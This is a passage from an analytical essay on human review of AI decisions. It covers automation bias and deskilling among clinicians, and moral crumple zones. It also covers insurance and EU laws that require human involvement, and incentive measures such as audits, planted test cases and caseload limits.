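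The sources made doctors more willing to accept both good and bad advice. The figures below cover only cases where either the doctor's first answer or the system's was right, but not both.

| | Doctor thought a source supported the system | Doctor thought no source did |
|---|---|---|
| System right: doctor switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| System wrong: doctor kept her own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

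The bottom row is based on only 48 decisions. The doctors also rated the sources, so one who found a wrong answer convincing may have rated its sources generously. But the result fits the table of conditions, because sources the system selected are not independent information. Explanations have a similar weakness. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and pictures explaining the AI's reasoning didn't remove the effect.

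Good and bad advice both seem to affect junior doctors most. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a 2025 study, a language model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists, and biased output greatly reduced the gain. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that juniors and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more when the output is hard to check. A hospital that uses AI to replace senior reviewers with cheaper junior ones may therefore get better decisions on most days but worse ones when the AI fails.

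### Radiologists who object less often

Studies that use written cases last an hour or two, but a hospital uses the same system for years. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The study covers more than 100,000 scans. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12%.

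The radiologists may have rejected fewer flags because they had learned that the AI was usually right, or because they had stopped looking as hard. The rejection rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations, because it doesn't show how many flags were false. If 10 of every 100 flags were false throughout, the radiologists were rejecting at least 20 real clots per 100 flags at the start, and the fall from 30 rejections to 12 was a great improvement. If 25 of every 100 were false, they are now accepting at least 13 false flags per 100.

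Each radiologist's monthly volume nearly doubled, while diagnostic speed stayed about the same and patient mortality didn't change. That is reassuring, although mortality is a crude measure of how well people read one kind of scan. Some radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots and others accepted nearly all of them, so at least some were probably rejecting far too many or far too few.

### Do doctors lose the skill?

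Using the system may make a reviewer less competent. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI can mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced such software in late 2021. The clinics then used it only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations without AI before and after the doctors had become used to it. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 unassisted examinations afterwards. The 19 doctors had each done more than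 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years of experience.

The drop is 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the clinics also became busier. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed them to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the three months after AI arrived, counting those done with AI, compared with 795 in the three months before. The doctors may have hurried, and the study has no record of how long they spent inspecting each bowel. Detection rates also fell most at the clinics where they had been highest, which would happen even without AI if those earlier rates were partly luck.

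On the days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than before the clinics had any AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated AI's benefit by comparing it with doctors whose skills AI had already weakened. But if the later patients had fewer adenomas, the rates with and without AI would both have fallen without any loss of skill. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that it's unclear whether the clinics had randomly assigned all the later patients examined without AI.

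Two other studies found no such loss. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one Japanese centre for three years. AI was available in half of the examination rooms, and detection in the other rooms didn't decline.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out that in the same data, doctors had found more invasive cancers in the rooms without AI. They suggested that the software might distract doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's group gave the numbers as 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it. The group argued that these cancers were large, averaging about 2 centimetres, and that the patients in the two sets of rooms probably differed in unrecorded ways. It also cautioned that studies of skill loss have differed too much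 to settle the question.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of taking the software away at three Norwegian clinics, where 13 doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The percentages below are the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

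| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly worse once they no longer had the software. But the less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by then, which could hide some loss of skill, and a few did very few examinations in the last phase. When Budzyń measured the Polish doctors' unassisted work, they were also still using AI on other days. Pedersen and colleagues think the loss may disappear once a doctor stops using the software.

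Experienced doctors may look less carefully while they are used to having AI help, but there is little evidence that a year or two of using it permanently damages their skill. These studies can't show what happens to a doctor who trains with AI from the beginning and never works without it.

A small loss of unassisted skill would also matter less if the software were always on and reliable. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals, in which AI raised detection for doctors at every skill level. But Zhou's unit at Stanford had tried similar software for three months and found no benefit.

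### Good advice that radiologists didn't use

Reviewers can also do harm by rejecting advice they should follow. The experiment in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, 2023) varied whether professional radiologists reading chest X-rays saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw facts about the patient that the AI lacked. A later analysis of the data covered 140 radiologists. The facts about the patient improved their performance on average, but the AI's predictions didn't.

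The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had seen themselves, although both came partly from the same image.

Suppose that one patient in ten has a disease, which is odds of 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a shadow that is six times as likely in a patient who has the disease, so the odds become 6 to 9, or a 40% chance. The AI then flags the image, and its flag is also six times as likely for a patient with the disease. What she should now believe depends on where the flag came from:

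| Basis of the AI's flag | Correct chance of disease | If she treats it as independent | If she also gives it half the proper weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different signs in the image | 80% | 80% | 62% |
| Only the shadow she has already seen | 40% | 80% | 62% |

Half weight here means multiplying the odds by the square root of 6 instead of by 6. A radiologist who does this trusts the AI too little when its prediction adds new evidence and too much when it only reflects evidence she already has. Telling her to trust AI more, or less, would correct one error and worsen the other. Moehring suggested two better remedies to MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy. Hospitals could train people to combine the two kinds of evidence, and developers could train AI to focus on what people overlook.

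These results seem to contradict the mammography experiment, in which radiologists trusted the AI far too much. This may be because Dratsch gave people a ready-made category, whereas Agarwal and colleagues gave them a probability they still had to interpret. But this can't be the whole explanation, because *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on AI recommendations that also re-analyses the radiology data, found the same tendency to underweight the AI's advice. The way researchers score the answers also matters. Trusting the AI looks like a fault in cases where it is wrong, and doubting it looks like a fault in cases where it is right, so the same person can show both faults in one session.

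The presentation can still change behaviour a great deal. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared doctors' reactions to two versions of an AI system, one of which used outside tools that the doctors could check. Doctors distrusted correct output 4.6% of the time with that version and 52.9% of the time with the other. The rates at which they trusted wrong output differed much less, at 23.9% and 27.4% respectively.

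In trials, doctors have repeatedly failed to get the full benefit of language models. According to *AI Consilium*, Goh and colleagues found no significant improvement in diagnostic reasoning when doctors had GPT-4, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a later trial on patient management, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they didn't clearly beat GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave its opinion before or after theirs, but doctors with AI again weren't clearly better than the AI alone.

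### Splitting the cases

Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz conclude that, unless people learn to combine the evidence better, an institution should give each case either to a human or to the AI, and only rarely to a human with AI advice. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) reached a similar conclusion from fact-checking experiments in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. People made less effort when the AI was confident. They also gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgement. The best policy let the AI decide when it was confident and sent uncertain cases to people along with its prediction, though showing them the prediction added almost nothing to the gain from splitting the cases.

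An invented example shows why splitting can work. The AI is confident in 70 of 100 cases.

| | 70 cases where the AI is confident | 30 uncertain cases | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 97% correct | 65% correct | 87 |
| Human alone | 88% correct | 80% correct | 86 |
| AI decides the confident cases, human decides the rest | 97% correct | 80% correct | 92 |

The split produces better results than either alone and gives the human more than three times as long for each case she reads. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, Pranav Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol make a similar argument for radiology and also reject full automation.

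The split depends on the AI being right when it is confident. In the example, two of the 70 confident answers are wrong and no person sees them, so the institution needs to check a random sample of the confident answers. It also has to decide who is responsible for those two errors. If a doctor still has to sign all 100 cases, she takes responsibility for 70 decisions that, by design, she did not review.

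### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for an accident, even if the operator had little control over what happened, and so protect the system and its makers. She named the problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

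One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. A light on the control panel went out when the system signaled the valve to close, so the operators thought it had closed. They then reduced the emergency cooling, which made the accident worse. Early accounts blamed the operators, although the information in the control room was misleading.

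Another example is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the plane lost the automatic protection that normally prevents a stall. One of the pilots pulled the nose up until the plane stalled, and it hit the water less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected. Much of the public discussion concerned the pilots' mistakes, but Elish emphasises that automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at that altitude before they had to take over in an emergency.

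Her most recent case is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car was driving itself with a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel. Investigators found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but did not recognise her as a pedestrian in its path. Uber had also set the car's built-in emergency braking to be off whenever Uber's own system was driving. Vasquez had been streaming a television programme on her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

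The operators in these cases did make serious mistakes. Investigators thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact. But people are poor at watching a machine that rarely fails, and Uber had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one. Both Vasquez and Uber could have prevented the death, but only Vasquez got a criminal record.

Elish chose the three accidents to explain the idea, and they can't show how often this happens. Experiments support part of the idea. In Bernstein's radiology experiments, jurors were harsher towards a radiologist when the AI had found what she missed, and in another experiment, mock jurors moved blame from the software to its user and the victim. But in the insurance disputes, the families are suing UnitedHealth and Humana, not the care coordinators, and Uber settled with Herzberg's family. Companies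 often pay the damages, while individuals are more likely to face discipline, criminal charges and bad publicity.

### Causing, answering for and deserving blame

A reviewer is causally responsible for a decision if her action made a difference to it. A simple test is to ask what would have happened if someone had replaced her with a button that always accepts the recommendation. This is the kind of responsibility that the evidence shows shrinking, at least in some workplaces. The radiologists came to reject far fewer of the flagged clots, and people at the software company that doubled its output reviewed a smaller share of the changes. A smaller causal role can mean better decisions, as when a reviewer stops rejecting correct recommendations. In Chanda's experiment, the doctors still made a large difference.

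Legal responsibility determines who pays damages, loses a licence or goes to prison. The evidence doesn't show that professionals are losing this responsibility. Courts still judge doctors against the standard of care, and AI can make a doctor's legal position worse. A reviewer can therefore lose much of her influence over a decision while her legal risk stays the same.

Most accounts of moral responsibility hold that people deserve blame only if they could have known better and acted differently. A medical director who had two minutes and a misleading summary seems to deserve less blame than one who had an hour and the full record. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines could create a "responsibility gap", in which nobody has enough control over a machine's behaviour to deserve the blame for it.

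This argument is about what people deserve, so an experiment alone could not establish it, and it fits the cases here rather poorly. People at the insurer decide how readily the software approves requests, and they set the reviewers' caseload and the target. They knew what they were choosing, or could have found out. The blame that the reviewer no longer deserves can reasonably pass to them, though outsiders may need a court order to learn who they are.

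Professionals may also feel less responsible when a system has already given an answer. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI made the Polish doctors less motivated, less focused and "less responsible", but they call this an assumption. They counted adenomas and didn't measure the doctors' attitudes.

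## Laws that require a human decision, and measures that change the incentives

Lawmakers worried about automated decisions have mostly responded by requiring a person to take part in them. In American health insurance, the rules differ in how much they forbid software to do.

| Rule | What it requires for a denial of care | What software can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage rule | A suitable health professional reviews it, "based on the circumstances of each specific individual" | Recommend the denial |
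| Nebraska, LB 77 | An algorithm "shall not be the sole basis" | Recommend the denial, if the insurer has another basis too |
| Arizona, HB 2175 | The medical director must "individually review" it and may not "rely solely" on any other source | Recommend the denial |
| California, SB 1120 | A clinician decides, and software "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care | Approve requests and prepare files |
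| Maryland, HB 820 | A physician decides, and software "may not deny, delay, or modify" care | Approve requests and prepare files |
| Texas, SB 815 | No automated system may make it "wholly or partly" | Approve requests, do administrative work and look for fraud |

### How far each rule goes

The Medicare Advantage wording comes from the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), a briefing for state lawmakers. The rule took effect in January 2024, and a month later CMS told insurers that a predicted length of stay can't be the only reason for ending nursing-home care. This covers tools like nH Predict, but a medical director can still agree with every prediction if she considers each patient's condition. CMS later proposed requiring plans to provide services equitably whether a human or an automated system is involved, but left this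 out of its final rule for 2026.

The Nebraska Statutes' *Artificial intelligence-based algorithm* bans a denial only if an algorithm is its sole basis. The state also requires insurers to tell doctors and members that they use AI. Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Nebraska's *Ensuring Transparency in Prior Authorization Act signed into law* adds that a physician must make each adverse decision and discuss it with the patient's doctor on request. That conversation may help patients more than the ban, because their doctor can supply a fact missing from the form.

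The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), in force since July 2026, bars the medical director from relying solely on "any other source", which would include a nurse's recommendation as well as a computer's. It does not mention AI, although an earlier version considered by the Legislature began by banning AI from denying claims. A medical director already had to sign every denial of prior authorisation, according to the Legislature's official summary, *HB2175* (2025). The Arizona Medical Association's *Physicians Celebrate New Law to Regulate Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare, Medical Claims* (2025) nevertheless presents the law as banning AI from being the final decision-maker.

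The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) has more detailed requirements. The clinician must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Software may not base its determination solely on group data, and regulators can inspect it. A denial sent to a doctor must include the name and direct phone number of the professional responsible. The state can fine a health plan for each failure, and a wilful violation by a plan is a crime. But California reserved these denials for licensed clinicians even before SB 1120. Maryland bans AI denials in *15-10B-05.1* of its insurance code, but it too already required a physician to take part, according to the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Use of AI for Utilization Review Denials*.

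Texas changed the wording of *S.B. No. 815* twice. The first version would have barred AI only as the "sole basis" of a denial. A later version would have barred software from even suggesting a denial or helping to make one. The Legislature passed the "wholly or partly" version, which covers plans issued or renewed since January 2026 and lets the insurance commissioner audit a reviewer's use of these systems at any time.

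These differences could matter if, as in Cigna's batch denials, software rejects a claim and a doctor signs the denial 1.2 seconds later. In Nebraska, the insurer could argue that the doctor's agreement was a second basis for the decision. That argument would probably fail in Arizona, because signing a batch is hardly an individual review. It would probably also fail in California, because nobody can consider a patient's history in a second. In Texas, the software has at least partly made the decision.

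If the doctor instead spends five minutes on a file and a summary that recommends denial, only the Texas law seems likely to forbid this, and even that is uncertain. The Kansas researchers read the Texas law as allowing AI only for administration and fraud detection. The National Health Law Program, an advocacy group, reads it in *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* as banning automated denials "without human oversight". Under that reading, the doctor could follow the software's recommendation.

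### Who escapes the rules

None of these laws clearly covers software that only approves requests. In the earlier example of an insurer with 1,000 requests, a strict setting quadrupled the wrongful denials even though doctors made every denial. California and Maryland forbid software to "delay" care, and a request the software doesn't approve has to wait for a person. An insurer would reply that the human review required by law causes the wait. The Kansas Legislative Research Department cites a survey in which 68% of companies selling individual health insurance used or were exploring AI to approve prior authorisation requests, and 12% to deny them. A ban on AI denials therefore forbids something most of these insurers say they don't do.

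State laws also don't cover many patients. Federal law largely overrides state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans, and it exempts most plans in which the employer pays the claims itself from state regulation. These self-funded plans cover more than 60% of workers insured through their jobs.

The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws further. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The National Health Law Program argues that an executive order can't override a state law, but warns that the threat of a lawsuit could discourage states from enforcing theirs. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (May 2026) described Congress as still considering AI legislation.

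Hollier (2024) reports in *States Challenge Automated Underwriting Systems* that the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and the main mortgage bankers' association also asked legislators to exempt the two companies from new laws on automated underwriting.

### When a score counts as a decision

The best-known European rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies to lenders, insurers and public agencies. It gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by national or EU law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

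Article 22 left a gap. If a credit agency calculated a score and a bank employee signed the refusal, the agency could claim it had decided nothing and the bank could claim a human had decided. The EU's Court of Justice largely closed this gap in December 2023. A bank had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA then declined to tell her how it had weighted her data. The German court handling the case noted that banks refuse almost all applicants whose scores are too low. The Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

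Under this test, an insurer's forecast of a nursing-home stay could count as a decision in Europe if the staff nearly always followed it, even if one of them signed the final decision. The court didn't say how much reliance is too much, and a lender may follow a score closely because it is accurate. In 2025, in a case about a customer who couldn't get a phone contract costing €10 a month, the court added that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data.

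In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act regulates how companies design high-risk systems. A person must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The system must also help that person stay aware of automation bias. Users of the system must separately choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. According to the National Law Review, an amendment in force since July 2026 has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

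Article 14 and the related duty cover competence and authority better than the other three conditions for a real review. They set no minimum time per case and don't protect a reviewer whose manager dislikes overrides. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak remedy, given that the doctors in Qazi's trial had just finished a course on evaluating AI output. Crootof and colleagues use the Act's 2021 draft as an example of how not to regulate human oversight.

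### Green's case against human oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies, including laws, official guidance and manuals for risk-assessment tools. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human input. These seven don't define "meaningful" precisely, but they suggest that reviewers should be able to disagree with the system, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information.

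Green objects that people can't reliably oversee algorithms. When they override an algorithm, they usually make the decision worse. Explanations of its output can make them trust wrong answers more, and automation bias persists after training. He also finds oversight close to contradictory, since governments adopt algorithms to predict better than their staff and then ask the same staff to check the predictions.

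Green also argues that oversight rules make bad algorithms acceptable and shift the blame. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consider a commercial risk score in sentencing because they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use a score that can't change any sentence. The court also required written warnings about the score's weaknesses, but Crootof and colleagues cite an experiment by Engel and Grgić-Hlača in which such warnings had limited effects.

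Green illustrates the shift in blame with the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit after a false facial recognition match. The vendors and the police chief blamed careless investigators. The chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time, yet he and the vendors had chosen to use it.

Green's first objection is strong as a claim about averages, but some reviewers do help. He acknowledges that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. Crootof and colleagues describe a more dramatic case at Michigan's unemployment agency, where software accused people of fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. An audit found that 93% of these automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44% when a human had reviewed the case. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and 44%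 is still terrible, but even a poor human check was probably much better than none at this agency.

Green proposes making agencies prove that an algorithm is suitable and that any human oversight works, then win public approval before using it. This would put the burden of proof on the agency, which chose the system, instead of on the employee who has to supervise it.

### Nine jobs for a human in the loop

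Crootof and colleagues argue that lawmakers fall into a trap when they list what people do well and what machines do well, then put a person in the loop to supply whatever the machine lacks. The two affect each other, so the combination can be slower than the machine and more rigid than the person. They also think that lawmakers rarely say what the person is for. They list nine possible roles, which in a health insurer's review might look like this:

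| Role | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Catches errors, unusual circumstances and bias |
| Resilience | Takes over when the system fails |
| Justificatory | Gives reasons that the patient can accept or contest |
| Dignitary | Treats the patient as a person, not a data record |
| Accountability | Answers for a wrongful denial |
| Stand-in | Serves as proof that somebody reviewed the case |
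| Friction | Slows the denials down |
| "Warm body" | Keeps a human job in existence |
| Interface | Helps the patient deal with the system |

Green's evidence is mostly about the corrective role. A reviewer who never improves a decision could still explain it or slow down mass denials. But the roles need different resources. An insurer can fill the accountability role with a doctor who has two minutes per file, while the corrective role may require half an hour and the full medical record.

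This supports the reply to Green that even a weak requirement makes someone responsible and gives patients something to enforce. The phone number California requires lets a doctor dispute a denial with the person who signed it. The families' remaining claim against UnitedHealth rests on the company's promise that clinicians would decide, and a legal duty could give other patients grounds for a similar claim.

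The reply works better for lawsuits than for ordinary denials, because few patients challenge a denial. The named doctor may also have been working to a target that someone else set. The requirement would be more useful if the insurer had to disclose the doctor's caseload and any targets along with her name.

### No measured effect yet

No published study seems to have tested whether these state laws changed denials, review times or overrides. Most of the laws are too new; Arizona's had been in force for only three months by October 2026. In California and Maryland, where clinicians already had to make the denials, even a careful study might find only a small change.

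Maryland's recent history shows that a physician requirement may do little by itself. The Maryland Hospital Association's *Workgroup to Study the Rise in Adverse Decisions* (2026) reports that the dollar value of care denied in the state's hospitals rose by 47%, or about $166 million, between 2019 and 2024. More than half of the adverse decisions that patients and providers appealed to the state were overturned. The association represents hospitals, which have a financial interest in these decisions. Rising prices would account for part of the increase, and the increase might have been larger without the requirement.

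Since October 2025, Maryland has required insurers to report whether they used AI or other software in making adverse decisions, according to the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Updates to Carrier Reporting Form for Adverse Decisions and Grievances* (2025). The first public report with this information is scheduled for December 2026, according to the Administration's *Questions for Group Discussion*. That report can cover only the last three months of 2025, and it won't show what would have happened without the law. A better test would compare an insurer's state-regulated plans with the self-funded employer plans it runs in the same state, before and after the law. A Maryland bill would also have required human review of complaints about AI-assisted denials, but its sponsor withdrew it in February 2026, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research* (2026).

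### Changing what the reviewer and the employer stand to lose

A human-review law can leave the deviation penalty, the caseload and the employer's savings as they were. Other measures act on them directly.

| Measure | Pressure it weakens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing agreements as well as overrides | The extra blame for errors made against the system | Experts' time to review decisions again |
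| Planting test cases | The lack of credit for catching an error | Time spent on invented cases, and the risk of acting on one |
| Limiting caseloads | The pressure to sign quickly | More staff or slower answers |
| Protecting reasoned overrides | Fear of discipline | Protection for some bad overrides |
| Making the institution liable | The employer's gain from harm that others bear | Higher premiums, and payment for some useless care |
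| Paying vendors a flat fee | The vendor's gain from each denial | Less reason to look for waste |

Auditing cases where the doctor followed the software, as well as those where she deviated, can remove the deviation penalty entirely. In the earlier example, she faced extra penalties of 1 for a needless test and 2 for a missed illness, but only for errors made against the software. Her threshold for testing was therefore 16.7% when the software recommended a test and 40% when it didn't. If the hospital applied the same penalties to errors made in line with the software, her threshold would be 2/(2 + 5), or about 29%, whatever the software recommended. This is slightly above the ideal 25%, which the hospital could restore by making the extra penalty for a missed illness three times the one for a needless test.

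Checking a random sample of all cases, instead of every override, needn't take more of an auditor's time. If a reviewer handles 60 cases a day and overrides the software in 12, an auditor who reads a random 5% of her cases reads three files instead of 12. Fannie Mae already makes lenders recheck a random sample of closed loans, including those its software approved, although these checks concern the data more than the judgement. The inspector general's study of Medicare Advantage also used a random sample, but only of denials. Auditors could make either kind of check fairer by judging each file before they learn what the software recommended or how the case turned out.

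Planting cases is a quick way to test whether a reviewer can catch errors. Airports have long tested their screeners by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real luggage. An insurer could test its reviewers with invented requests paired with wrong recommendations. Suppose it plants 20 errors and requires a reviewer to catch at least six. A reviewer who catches half of all errors would pass 98% of the time, and one who catches a tenth would pass only 1% of the time. At 60 cases a day, 20 errors are less than 2% of a month's work. The insurer also has to plant correct recommendations, or a reviewer could pass by overriding everything. Planted cases suit claims, loans and stored scans much better than emergency care, where an invented patient would take a nurse away from a real one.

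American laboratories have a precedent for limiting caseloads. After newspapers reported in 1987 that overworked technicians were missing cervical cancers, Congress ordered limits on their work. A technician may now examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, which allows just under five minutes each. A limit on the number of cases is harder to fake than a minimum time per file. At five minutes a claim, Cigna's 300,000 denials would have taken 25,000 hours, the work of about 75 full-time doctors over those two months. Cigna would probably have paid many of the small claims instead, so requiring review could reduce denials even if no doctor ever disagreed with the software.

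In Texas, a nurse who believes an assignment would violate her duty to a patient can invoke "safe harbor" in writing, and her employer may not retaliate while a committee of her peers reviews the assignment. A similar rule for overrides could protect anyone who records, before the outcome is known, a specific fact that the system lacked. The dialysis catheter that Hart noticed would qualify, but a vague dislike of the software would not. Green mentions agencies that require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for every override, which adds work for professionals without offering them any protection in return.

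Making the institution liable gives an incentive to the people who choose the software and set the caseload. American veterans' hospitals already work this way, since their patients generally have to sue the federal government instead of the doctor, though the arrangement wasn't designed to encourage overrides. Liability is often much weaker in coverage disputes. A patient with an employer plan can usually recover only the benefit she should have received, plus legal costs. If an insurer wrongly denies treatments worth $5,000 each, and patients appeal 11.5% of the denials and win 67% of the appeals, as in Medicare Advantage, the insurer pays an average of only $385 per denied treatment. To remove the gain from wrongful denials, it would have to lose about $65,000 each time a patient won. Damages that large would also push insurers to approve treatments that don't work, so a regulator might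 do better to check denials at random and catch more of the wrongful ones.

Federal rules for Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, already forbid plans from paying reviewers in ways that reward denying necessary care. CMS did the opposite when it promised WISeR's vendors a share of the savings. Medicare's recovery audits use a compromise, in which contractors earn a percentage of the improper payments they find but must return the fee if an appeal overturns their finding. At the appeal rates above, a vendor under this rule would return less than 8% of its fees for wrongful denials. A flat fee removes the vendor's direct gain from denials, but an insurer that still profits from them can choose a stricter vendor when the contract ends.
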